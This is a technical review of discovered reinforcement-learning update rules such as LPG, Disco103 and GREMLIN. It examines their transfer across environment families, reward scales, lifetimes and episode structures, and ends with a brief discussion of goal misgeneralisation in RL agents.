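Transfer can succeed even when the guarantee is vacuous, and LPG's agents did exceed human level on 14 Atari games. Total variation counts every difference between two families, including differences that no rule can detect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues call this kind of distance overly strict and replace it with one that counts only differences the available classifiers can detect. A similar distance for update rules would be the largest gap, over all candidate rules, between a rule's average return in one family and in the other. It could be well below 1 for grid worlds and Atari, since LPG never receives the screen or the identity of an action. But measuring it would require running the rules on Atari, which would already show how well they score there.

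Even a small distance between the training and target distributions is not sufficient. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. The training points all have the label 0, and the target points, which lie in between them, all have the label 1. The available classifiers divide the line at a threshold and can barely tell the two sets of points apart. Some threshold fits each set perfectly, but none works for both, and the one that fits the training points is wrong on nearly all the target points. The paper proves that, without labelled examples from the target, a guarantee requires similar distributions and a single classifier that does well on both.

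For update rules, the second condition is easier to believe. A2C learns in both grid worlds and Atari games, and LPG's form can represent A2C, so at least one candidate works in both families. Discovery on grid worlds alone may still produce a different rule that works just as well there but worse on Atari.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* breaks the possible drop in performance into three parts. As a fraction of the largest possible return, the drop is at most

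$$\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\eta;\mathcal{E}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\theta_i;\mathcal{E}_i \mid \eta)}{n}}$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between training and target environments, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The middle term reflects how strongly the rule η depends on the particular environments in the training set, and it shrinks as their number n grows. The last term is based on how much each trained agent θ_i retains about its own environment. It does not vanish however many environments there are. For discovered rules it is probably large, because an agent that starts from random parameters and learns a maze has to store a good deal about that maze.

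The starting states, the dynamics and the rewards each contribute to the divergence in the first term. The dynamics and rewards can contribute at every step of an episode. If together they add 0.001 per step, a 500-step episode brings the first term to about 1, where the limit becomes useless. If a training environment allows a transition that is impossible in the target, the divergence is infinite. The analysis also considers the case where the target tasks are a subset of the training tasks, which avoids this problem but requires the generator to already cover the target.

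The proofs assume independently drawn tasks, finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. The breakdown also compares dynamics state by state, so it is hard to apply to a grid world and an Atari game, which have no states in common.

### Random neural networks as games

Gaspard's generator, GREMLIN, makes games with no theme, picture or map. The state is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, the agent has four actions, and every episode lasts 128 steps. The agent observes the state and the fraction of the episode that remains.

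A neural network with random weights, which never learns, determines what happens next. It takes in the state, eight random numbers that stand for the chosen action and, in about a quarter of games, some noise. From these it computes a proposed state u_t, and the game moves part of the way towards it:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,s_t + \alpha\,u_t$$

Each game has its own α, between 1/16 and 1. At 1/16 the state changes slowly and a single action has little effect, while at 1 the state moves straight to the proposal. Other random settings control how strongly the current state and the action affect the proposal.

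Two more random networks define the reward. One, the anchor, picks an action for every state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it chooses differently. The other, f, gives the next state a score between −1 and 1:

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \text{anchor}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(s_{t+1})$$

The agent gets 0.2 if it follows the anchor into a state that scores 0.4, but −0.3 if it reaches an equally good state by another action. Another action is sometimes better, because it can lead to states that score higher for many steps afterwards. But the agent gets informative feedback at every step, so it can often improve without planning far ahead.

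### How sixteen games passed the screen

Most random networks would make poor games. If the anchor nearly always chose the same action, for example, an agent could do well by repeating it. Gaspard therefore rejected any anchor that chose the same action in more than 75% of 256 starting states, and tried up to 32 anchors before discarding a game.

Gaspard tested whether learning helped in each of the remaining games by training two agents for 65,536 steps with Double DQN, a variant of DQN. A game passed only if both agents clearly beat both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions.

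From the first 48 games to pass, Gaspard chose sixteen for discovery: the eight where learning had the largest advantage over the simple patterns, four of the five remaining games on which both Double DQN agents also beat the anchor, and four drawn at random from the rest. Only the games in the second group require an agent to do better than copy the anchor. Gaspard cautions that even in those games, beating the anchor does not prove that a game needs exploration or long-term credit assignment.

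Because of this selection, the sixteen games are not the independent draws from the generator that the formula for ε assumes. The screen may also favour DQN in later comparisons, because a close relative of DQN can learn each of them quickly.

Discovery started from random rule parameters and followed DiscoRL's method with much smaller agents. Thirty-two agents trained at a time, with lifetimes between 100,000 and a million steps. The whole run took 224.8 million steps and 616 GPU-hours on eight shared graphics cards. Agents trained for 181.8 million of those steps, enough for roughly 700 lifetimes (45 per game) at the average length of about 250,000 steps. The remaining steps were used to measure the agents' performance for the meta-gradient.

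### Results on generated games

Gaspard then froze the rule and trained two new agents on each generated game, for 4 million steps each. On the scale from random play (0) to DQN (1), the new rule averaged 0.97 on the eight games with the largest advantage for learning, 0.98 on the four where Double DQN had beaten the anchor, and 0.88 on the four random picks. DQN had the higher return on all sixteen games, though often only slightly. DQN also learned much faster. On the games where Double DQN had beaten the anchor, it had reached 0.99 after 500,000 steps, when the new rule was at 0.74.

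To test generalisation within the family, the rule was run on four more games, drawn at random from the 32 that had passed the screen but were not used in discovery. It closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, and beat DQN on one of the four. On the four randomly picked discovery games, which are the fairest comparison because they came from the same pool, it closed 88%. With so few games and agents, this difference means little, but there is no sign that the rule had overfitted to its training games. For sixteen independent games and 1,000 candidate rules, the statistical limit would have allowed a drop of 0.58.

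Disco103 was discovered on human-designed games and had never trained on random networks like the sixteen discovery games used to find the GREMLIN rule. It still beat the GREMLIN rule on seven of those sixteen games. By this count, it did nearly as well as the GREMLIN rule.

### Results on human-designed tasks

Gaspard also tested the rules on six tasks designed by people. Two are Acrobot (the pendulum task) and LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The other four are the Atari games played from the console's memory. Each rule trained five agents per task for 4 million steps. The table gives their mean final return and standard deviation. The last column, calculated from the means, shows the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that the GREMLIN rule closed.

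| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 ± 1 | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −185 ± 11 | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.42 ± 0.11 | 3.48 ± 2.82 | 1.55 ± 0.52 | 9.18 ± 1.09 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 ± 6 | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 ± 10 | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 | 49% |
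| Seaquest | 75 ± 3 | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 | 37% |

The GREMLIN rule beat its untrained version on all six tasks but did not beat DQN on any of them. The improvement is clearest on LunarLander and Seaquest, where all five of its agents outscored all five agents of the untrained rule. So some of what the rule learned from random networks carries over to quite different tasks. But the rule closed only about 43% of the gap on average, compared with 96% on the held-out generated games.

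Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, and beat the GREMLIN rule on every task except Breakout. The Atari games were in Disco103's discovery set, which gave it an advantage there, but it also beat the GREMLIN rule on Acrobot and LunarLander, which were new to both rules.

The test may understate how well both discovered rules perform, because their agents sampled actions from their policies during evaluation, while DQN's agents always took the action with the highest estimated value.

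### Why the rule fell short of DQN

The rule may have transferred poorly because its training games had too little variety. They all came from one narrow design, and the rule's results dropped sharply outside it. This fits the theory, in which good performance within one family guarantees nothing about other families. Disco103 has the same form and trained the same kind of agent, but it learned from a much wider range of games and did better on Acrobot and LunarLander. This also suggests that variety matters, but it isn't decisive, because Disco103 also had far more training. Gaspard adds that the held-out games are a poor measure of how much of the space of possible games the generator covers.

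**Too little training.** The rule was trained on 150 times less experience than Disco57, which is a large handicap, although agents that learn from short lists of numbers should need less than agents that learn from images. The rule already closed almost the whole gap to DQN on most of its sixteen training games, so more discovery on the same games could not raise their final scores much. It could still help agents learn faster, since they were well behind DQN at 500,000 steps. Faster learning might help on LunarLander, where the rule's agents improved from −53 at 500,000 steps to 47 at 4 million.

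**Short episodes and dense rewards.** The generated games last 128 steps and give a reward at every step. Acrobot can last 500 steps, LunarLander 1,000 and the Atari games 27,000 decisions, and actions in these tasks can end an episode early. In Acrobot the agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, which it can only do after building up momentum. A rule discovered on GREMLIN's games may have had little training on problems like these. If this were the main weakness, though, Acrobot should have been one of the worst of the six results, but it closed the largest share of the gap. Slow progress on Acrobot is consistent with the explanation, while the poor result on Space Invaders, where points come often, is not.

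**Unsuitable agents.** A good rule can perform poorly if the agent's network is too small or its learning rate is wrong. Size is unlikely to be the main problem, since DQN learned all six tasks with a network of similar size. The learning rate is harder to rule out, because all the discovered rules used 0.01 on every task, while DQN used 0.0003. Disco103 barely improved on the untrained rule on Breakout, a game from its own discovery set, so something about these agents or their short lifetimes probably held it back. The same problem could have affected the GREMLIN rule.

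The four explanations may all be partly right. Gaspard's single discovery run used the anchor, the screening and the gradual state changes together, so we don't know which parts of the generator helped.

### More games, or a better generator?

Gaspard suggests comparing discovery on a fixed set of games with discovery on a constant supply of new ones, using the same total number of steps. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a different kind of learner in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. Their network keeps its parameters fixed after meta-training and learns a new task through its memory of what has happened so far. Each time, they trained it on 128,000 recorded sequences of play, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 generated tasks.

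They measured how much experience in a new task reduced the network's error in predicting the best action. The reduction was at most 17.9% after training on 100 tasks, 38.0% with 1,000, 84.4% with 10,000 and at least 84.8% with 128,000. They suggest that a network trained on few tasks memorises them and only has to work out which one it is in, whereas a network trained on many has to learn how to learn. But going from 10,000 to 128,000 tasks brought almost no further gain, and the network became slower to adapt.

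*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes an even sharper change in networks that learn to classify images. At around 6,000 tasks, some training runs reached a general solution while others still memorised, and almost none fell in between. If rule discovery has a threshold like this, a single run near it could be very misleading.

These numbers probably do not apply directly to a DiscoRL-type rule. A network that receives the observations can recognise a task, but a DiscoRL-type rule works from the agent's outputs, rewards and actions instead. This makes individual games harder to memorise, which may be why sixteen games were enough for the GREMLIN rule to generalise within its family.

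The choice of generator also had a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on tasks from an older generator, Garnet. On a scale where random play is 0% and an optimal policy is 100%, the Garnet-trained network scored 99% on small Garnet tasks but 48% on tasks of the same size from their own generator, AnyMDP. On a simplified pendulum task it scored 0%, while the network trained on AnyMDP scored 73% to 92%, depending on the strength of gravity.

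AnyMDP makes valuable states exponentially harder to reach by random actions, and its tasks can end in success or failure. In Garnet tasks, random play reaches states much more evenly. A network trained on Garnet tasks may therefore get few problems that need systematic exploration, however many tasks it trains on. GREMLIN's games give constant feedback, so they may also rarely require such exploration.

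In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) argue that designing the distribution of synthetic environments should be a main research goal. They trained a network only on generated environments with two to a few dozen states. It then solved a 5 × 5 grid world in a median of 6 episodes, compared with 53 for UCB-VI, a hand-designed algorithm that explores systematically, and 1,205 for Q-learning. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes, the figures were 27, 46 and 1,014. These are mild tests of transfer, because the generator often arranges states in grids and combines step penalties with occasional rewards. Zighem and Vie expect difficulties with much larger environments, and leave open how well the method works when the generator is a poor match for the target.

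One way to get a close match is to learn the environment. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) uses a neural network as the environment, and an outer loop based on evolution strategies adjusts the network so that agents trained in it do well on a chosen real task. The method produces agents rather than update rules, but the same outer loop could in principle shape environments for rule discovery. The loop would need access to the target task throughout, so that task could no longer be used to test out-of-distribution transfer.

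## Which changes other than a new game make a rule fail?

A rule that does badly on a new game may be failing because of some other change. The agents may train for longer or shorter than those used in discovery, earn rewards of a different size, or face a task with no separate episodes. Two studies varied such conditions roughly one at a time. In 2024 Jackson and colleagues varied the length of the agent's lifetime, and in September 2026 Luo tested Disco103 on small tasks with altered rewards, controls and episodes.

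### Why a short window favours quick gains

LPG's outer loop scores each change to the rule by the returns agents earn within five updates. In an invented example, a grid world has an object worth 0.2 near the start and another worth 1 far away. Rule A makes agents settle for the near object, while rule B keeps them exploring. Agents trained with A average a return of 0.15 after five updates and 0.2 after 2,000, while those trained with B average 0.05 after five and 0.9 after 2,000. B is much better over the whole lifetime, but A scores higher over a five-update window. Moving the window along the lifetime does not help, because exploration still lowers returns inside the window and raises them only after it ends.

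Researchers had already found this bias in learned optimisers, which are update rules learned for ordinary neural-network training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short windows favour small learning rates. A smaller rate can reduce the error at once, because noise in the data then moves the parameters less, but it slows later progress. Even with a window of 100 steps, the outer loop produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

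In an experiment from *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), the outer loop started close to the best learning rate for a small image classifier. The summed gradients from a series of very short windows tended to point opposite to the true gradient, so the outer loop lowered the rate and made the results worse.

A longer window may not help much either. According to *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022), there is no reason to expect the bias to shrink steadily as the window grows. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes how many researchers working on learned optimisers have turned to evolution strategies instead. One version, PES, also works through training in short segments, but it avoids the bias by keeping a record of earlier perturbations and using the results of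 later segments to evaluate them.

### A rule that knows how much time is left

LPG has no information about how long an agent will train, so it uses the same schedule for every lifetime. If that schedule keeps agents exploring long enough for a long lifetime, agents with a short lifetime will still be exploring when training ends.

Jackson and colleagues created temporally-adaptive LPG (TA-LPG) by giving LPG two more inputs, n/N and log N, where n is the number of steps taken so far and N is the total number in the agent's lifetime. After one million steps, these inputs are 0.25 and 15.2 if the lifetime is four million steps, and 0.06 and 16.6 if it is 16 million. The rule can respond to the longer lifetime by keeping the agent exploring for longer.

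They discovered TA-LPG with evolution strategies. Levels differ in how much return they offer, so a perturbed version of the rule could score well merely by drawing a generous level. To prevent this, they tested perturbations in opposite pairs and gave both members of a pair the same level:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,\mathcal{E}}\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\big(G(\eta+\sigma\epsilon,\,\mathcal{E}) - G(\eta-\sigma\epsilon,\,\mathcal{E})\big)\Big]$$

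Here ε is a random perturbation of the rule's parameters η, σ sets its size, and G is the final return on level 𝓔. In practice they used only which member of the pair did better, not by how much, so a level with returns in the hundreds counts for no more than one with returns below 1.

They then trained new agents with TA-LPG and LPG on grid worlds held out from discovery and on Minigrid, another set of grid-based tasks. They also used evolution strategies to discover LPG, so the rules differed mainly in TA-LPG's two extra inputs. TA-LPG's agents had a higher final return at every lifetime length tested. On a grid world with sparse rewards, they reached the best score in an eighth of the steps LPG's agents needed. On one with dense rewards, they kept improving after LPG's agents had levelled off.

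TA-LPG's agents with longer lifetimes usually had lower return at any given step but higher return at the end. Their policies also stayed random for longer. The rule had learned to trade early return for a better final result, which a five-update window discourages. Adding a tuned learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference, so slowing the updates over time was not enough on its own.

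These tests are good evidence that TA-LPG adapts to the time available, but weaker evidence that it works over lifetimes longer than those used in discovery. Jackson and colleagues describe the test lengths as unseen, but they do not give the range used in discovery, so some or all of the test lengths may lie within it.

A second rule, TA-LPO, gives better evidence of whether a rule can work over longer lifetimes. It trains agents on a PPO-like objective with a learned part that also receives n/N. Jackson and colleagues discovered it on a single simplified Atari game, with one fixed lifetime length, and it then beat PPO on a wide range of simulated robot-control tasks. Agents trained for 10 million steps in the simplified Atari games and 50 million in the robot-control tasks. If discovery used the usual 10 million steps, the rule worked over lifetimes five times as long as the one used to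 discover it. The fraction n/N may help because it always runs from 0 to 1, whereas log N can exceed every value used in discovery.

When TA-LPG was discovered with meta-gradients instead of evolution strategies, the agents' returns were lower at every lifetime length. The size of the updates changed as n/N rose, but in almost the same way for every N, so the rule had not learned to use the total length. One would expect this from a short window, in which returns barely depend on how many steps follow. The comparison used random grid worlds from the training distribution, so it doesn't show which rule transfers better to other environments.

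### Interfering with Disco103's memory

Disco103 also came from meta-gradients, but it has a lifetime memory. Luo interfered with this memory to see which kinds of change it helps the rule handle. Most of the tests use versions of Catch, and the agents have small networks. Scores again run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play.

In different runs, Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, froze its contents, or transplanted it from one agent, the donor, into a new one. In some of the transplant runs the memory could then change as usual, and in others Luo restored the donor's version after every update.

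The rule's parameters stay fixed while the agent keeps learning. An agent with a frozen memory can therefore still adapt to a change, because its network weights keep updating.

Disco103 did well in Luo's longest runs, which were on a 24 × 24 version of Catch and lasted 1.16 million steps, only about 6% of the shortest agent lifetime used in discovery. With a learning rate of 0.01, its agents came close to their final score of 0.974 after about 133,000 steps. With a rate of 0.0003, they took about 500,000 steps to come close to their final score of 0.995. A2C finished at 0.970, which is not reliably different from either score.

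With the standard index for one coefficient in the value calculation, the gap between Disco103 and A2C was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Luo's code earlier took that coefficient from one step too late, and Disco103 finished 0.39 behind A2C, which would have suggested a failure here.

### Very small rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it does change the numbers that enter the update rule. Disco103 has two ways to keep track of reward scale. One is its lifetime memory, and the other is a set of running averages used to normalise its inputs. Luo disabled each in turn. The scores below are for Catch, with the multiplier divided out again:

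| Rewards multiplied by | Normal | Memory reset | Averages held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Luo counts a reward scale as usable if the score is at least 0.8. By that standard, the normal rule works across six powers of ten, and across three when its memory is reset. All the failures occur with small rewards. At the two smallest scales, the rule needs both its memory and its running averages.

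The usable range may be five powers of ten rather than six, because the normal rule scored only 0.679 at the smallest scale in a separate set of 12 runs. The two sets of runs used different graphics cards, but chance alone could explain the difference in results.

A2C was more sensitive to reward scale. It scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but close to zero when Luo multiplied them by 0.001 or 1,000. Adding PopArt, a standard method for normalising value estimates, raised A2C's score to 0.996 with the large rewards but did not help with the small ones.

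In the transplants, the contents of the memory mattered when rewards were small. With rewards at a thousandth of their usual size, new agents scored 0.897 if their memory came from a donor trained at the same scale. If the donor had trained with rewards a million times larger, they scored 0.531 when the memory could change and 0.017 when Luo kept restoring the donor's memory. With large rewards, all the agents scored about 0.99 whatever their memory contained. The rule might therefore do worse if rewards shrink sharply partway through a lifetime, though it could partly recover by revising its memory. Luo did not test this.

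Results varied across other tasks. On CatchDense, where rewards come more often, the usable range of reward scales again spanned six powers of ten with normal memory and three with memory reset. On CatchLong, where episodes last longer, it spanned only three and two powers of ten, respectively. With normal memory, the rule scored 0.961 on CatchLong with ordinary rewards but 0.144 when rewards were a thousandth of their normal size. In a simplified version of Atari's Breakout, Disco103 worked at all five scales tested, from a hundredth to a hundred times normal size, even with its memory reset. In a simplified Freeway, its agents earned only about 15% to 17% of their usual reward rate when rewards were a tenth or a hundredth of normal size, although this varied widely between runs.

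The rule does fail on CatchLong and Freeway in these setups. An unsuitable baseline cannot explain the results, because Disco103 was compared with itself at another reward scale. Users may be able to avoid the problem by scaling up small rewards before training, since large rewards caused no trouble in any of these tasks.

### Tasks without episodes

Luo separately tested hiding the signal that an episode has ended and making the task never end. When Luo hid the signal in Catch but still started a new ball after each episode, Disco103 scored 0.997 instead of 0.998, while A2C fell from 0.996 to 0.001. A2C recovered to 0.992 when Luo supplied an artificial signal every 29 steps, so the missing signal had caused the drop.

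In CatchStream, the ball bounces forever and the paddle never returns to its starting position. On the same 0-to-1 scale, where 1 is the best possible reward rate, Disco103 scored 0.939, DQN 0.769 and A2C 0.006. In Tracking, where the agent follows a target that wanders across eight columns, DQN scored 0.964 and Disco103 0.731. DQN also learned faster, and all of its runs reached the performance threshold, compared with only half of Disco103's.

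Disco103 agents showed a weakness on Tracking, but the rule may not be the cause, because the agents differed from DQN in other ways. DQN's replay buffer held 100,000 steps and Disco103's about 29,000, and the two also used different learning rates and exploration methods. The same differences make Disco103's lead on CatchStream hard to interpret. Together, the results on the two tasks suggest that a lack of episodes alone does not prevent the rule from working.

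### Changes partway through a lifetime

In another set of tests, the task changed after 87,000 steps and the agents trained for 87,000 more. Disco103's apparent lead over DQN after the controls reversed in Catch depended on their unequal replay buffers. DQN's original buffer could hold 100,000 steps, so it still contained all the agent's experience when the controls reversed. Halfway through the remaining training, more than half of its contents still came from before the change, when moving left had the opposite effect, so DQN was learning from examples that were now wrong. With a capacity of 28,672 steps, which matched Disco103's, all the old experience was gone a third of the way through. When Luo emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, DQN recovered faster still and beat Disco103 by 0.315 on average over the remaining steps.

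The comparison with unequal buffers mostly measured how quickly each system discarded old data. Disco103's agents learned the reversed controls and finished at 0.965, slightly above DQN with the matched buffer. But they recovered more slowly, taking about 46,000 steps on average to return to a score of 0.8, while DQN took 31,000.

When Luo moved the reward to a different outcome instead, Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.070 over DQN with the matched buffer and finished at 1.000, while DQN reached 0.736. Unequal buffers had exaggerated a real advantage of the Disco103 system here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

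On simplified Breakout, the conclusion again depends on whether we compare final returns or the losses caused by the change. Disco103 trained the best agents both with and without the change, but its agents also lost the most. After the controls reversed, they finished with a return of 8.8, compared with 5.2 for A2C and 5.3 for PPO. They reached 12.3 when nothing changed, so the reversal reduced their return by nearly 30%, while A2C's and PPO's returns fell by less than 10%.

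Freezing the rule's memory before the change made little difference in any of these tests, so the agents seem to have recovered mainly because their own networks kept learning.

### Rewards that are hard to find

DeepSea tests exploration. The agent moves down a grid one row at a time and must go right at every step to reach a reward of 1. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the penalties total 0.01 over the full path. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success in one attempt at depth 12, and 1 in 65,536 at depth 16.

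Agents had about 12,000 episodes at each depth. Disco103, A2C and DQN solved the task in most of their 15 runs at depths up to 12, while PPO did so only at depth 8. At depth 14, DQN succeeded in four runs, Disco103 in two and A2C in none, and no algorithm succeeded at depth 16. By this measure, Disco103 explores about as well as the better hand-designed algorithms.

Luo also recorded whether agents ever reached the reward, and compared them with agents that always act at random:

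| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

Disco103's agents found the reward less often than random play did. Their final returns suggest that they had learned to avoid the small penalty for going right by going left, and so never reached the large reward. Random agents go right about half the time and lose about 0.005 per episode. At depth 16, A2C's agents were still losing almost exactly that much, but Disco103's were losing only 0.00005. This is a failure of exploration, and DQN shows signs of it too. Discovery with short windows would encourage this kind of behaviour, though these tests do not show that the windows caused it.

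Adding a bonus for varied actions did not fix the problem. The deepest level that most runs solved fell from 12 to 10, although the learning rate also changed.

### From small tasks to large ones

With small tasks, Luo could change one condition, usually repeat each test 12 to 18 times, and know the score for perfect play. These tests can show that Disco103 is capable of a particular failure, and sometimes which part of the rule is involved, but not how often or how severely the failure will happen in a large game.

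Some of Luo's results changed even between two small tasks. On an 8 × 8 Catch grid, agents that didn't train their discovered predictions or their prediction of the next policy finished just as well and recovered slightly faster from reversed controls. On a 16 × 16 grid, removing the same training cut the final score from 0.990 to 0.221 even when the task stayed the same. A study that used only the smaller grid might have concluded that training these predictions was unnecessary.

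The memory's importance also varied between tasks. Resetting it did little harm on simplified Breakout but almost entirely stopped the agents from learning on simplified Freeway. Luo repeated the resetting test on OPEN, a learned optimiser for reinforcement learning, and found a clear benefit from memory in only one of six conditions.

Luo's tasks also differ from Disco103's discovery conditions in ways that were not being tested. Most of the Catch runs that tested reward scale lasted 116,000 steps, less than 1% of the shortest lifetime in discovery, and the networks were much smaller. The rule might handle small rewards better if it had more time to adjust. Luo could not check this at full scale because the agents never learned to play the full version of Pong.

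### Weak agents, or agents with another goal?

All these studies measure return, which can be low either because the rule trains agents that can do very little in the new environment or because it trains capable agents that pursue something other than the reward.

For trained agents, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where an agent acts incompetently in a new setting, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, an agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place. Longer training or a larger network may help a weak agent, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

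*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal. If the cheese in a maze is nearly always in the corner during training, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to almost the same behaviour, so an agent can learn either goal and earn a high return. When the cheese is elsewhere, an agent that learned to go to the corner no longer earns a high return.

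Something similar could in principle happen to an update rule. Disco57's predictions often spike before a large reward. A rule might come to favour actions that lead to such spikes, which would work well in games where rewards follow the spikes but could train agents in other games to seek out the spikes and ignore the reward. Nobody has shown that Disco57 or any other discovered rule does this.

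No published experiment on a discovered update rule appears to have separated the two causes. In the closest test, Luo reversed the sign of the rewards in Catch, so that agents had to do the opposite of what they had learned. Disco103's agents finished with a perfect score on the new reward. If the rule had simply trained them to catch balls, they would have kept catching them. But the test covers one simple task on which the rule succeeds, so it doesn't show what agents are doing when their return is low.

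In DeepSea, Disco103's agents learned to avoid the penalty for moving right. That penalty is part of the reward, so the agents were pursuing the reward short-sightedly rather than pursuing a different goal.

In a proper test, the experimenter would take agents with low returns, stop their training and look for something they do consistently well. The experimenter could then change the environment so that the suspected goal and the reward lead to different places, for example by moving the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that selecting environments for high regret produces such situations automatically, as long as the agent is ignoring the true goal. GROOVE selects levels by a form of regret when it discovers rules, so it might also make rules with this fault less likely, but its evaluation measured only return.

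## How much does the structure built into a rule help it transfer?

A rule can exploit a regularity in its training environments only if its inputs reveal the regularity and its outputs can act on it. Suppose the exit is to the east in every training maze. A rule that receives the agent's actions directly can learn to make every agent go east, and it will then fail when the exit is to the west. LPG cannot learn this because its inputs don't identify which action the agent took. To prevent the same failure in the less restricted rule, the experimenter would need to train it on mazes with exits on all sides. Restricting a rule can therefore partly substitute for varying its training environments.

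Restricting the set of candidate rules can also leave fewer that do well in one family of environments and badly in another, but it may remove the best rule too.

### One network as both agent and algorithm

The least restricted design uses one network as both the agent and its update rule. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a recurrent network receives the state, its own last action, the reward and a marker for the end of an episode, and chooses the next action. Its weights stay fixed while it learns a new task, and what it learns is stored in its hidden state, which carries over between episodes. The outer loop trains the weights to maximize total reward over a series of episodes. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that this encourages exploration without explicit instruction, because learning about a task early raises the reward from later episodes.

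Duan and colleagues first tried RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected 83.5 payouts on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method based on optimality theory, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method, so it could represent a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

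RL² was also trained on 1,000 small first-person mazes and tested on 1,000 new ones. In the best run, successful attempts took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so the network had remembered something about where the target was. It also reached the target in over 95% of episodes in larger mazes. Apart from the larger mazes and some extra episodes, these tests used tasks from the same families as training.

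### A learned loss that receives observations

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates the rule from the agent by learning a loss function, a formula whose value the agent's training tries to reduce. Ordinary backpropagation then determines how each of the agent's weights should change. The loss takes as input the agent's observations, actions and policy outputs over its last 512 or 1,024 steps. Evolution strategies adjust the loss to increase the final return of agents that start from random parameters.

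The discovery tasks came from narrow families, such as one-legged hopping robots with varying gravity, friction and body mass. On these families, EPG trained agents faster than PPO did. In several of them it did so without receiving any rewards at test time, so the loss must have encoded what earns reward in that family. In a family that rewarded something else, such a loss would presumably train agents to do the wrong thing.

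Houthooft and colleagues also compared EPG with RL² outside the training distribution. They trained both on a simulated four-legged "ant" with goals always to its right, then moved the goals to its left. On rightward goals, RL² succeeded almost at once, and EPG's agents reached about the same level after 8,192 steps. On leftward goals, the RL² ant kept walking right, but more slowly, while EPG trained new ants to go left. For this task, EPG's loss also received a signal about the goal that distinguished the two directions. RL² had specialised in walking right because its weights contained the behaviour as well as the learning algorithm.

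EPG was less robust to longer lifetimes. When the rule was discovered on the hopper with lifetimes of 128 updates, its agents deteriorated and then collapsed as training continued towards 1,536 updates. A change to the training conditions fixed this without changing the rule's form. During discovery, each agent started from a randomly chosen policy that earlier agents had learned, instead of from random parameters.

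Houthooft and colleagues do not expect a loss discovered on the ant task to be useful on Space Invaders. In their view, EPG gives up generality for performance.

### A general objective and an ordinary value function

In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber removed observations from the rule's inputs. Their rule, MetaGenRL, is an LSTM that processes experience backwards. At each step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would choose, the time, and value estimates for the current and next states. The rule has about 15,000 parameters, while each agent has 384,000.

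The value estimates come from a critic, a network that people designed and that learns by ordinary bootstrapping. The critic also guides discovery. If α denotes the parameters of the learned objective L and φ those of the agent's policy π, the outer loop follows

$$\nabla_\alpha\, Q_\theta\big(s, \pi_{\phi'}(s)\big), \qquad \phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\alpha$$

where Q_θ is the critic's estimate of the value of an action. The objective changes the policy from φ to φ′, the critic estimates how good the new policy's action is, and the derivative gives the change to α that would have improved that estimate.

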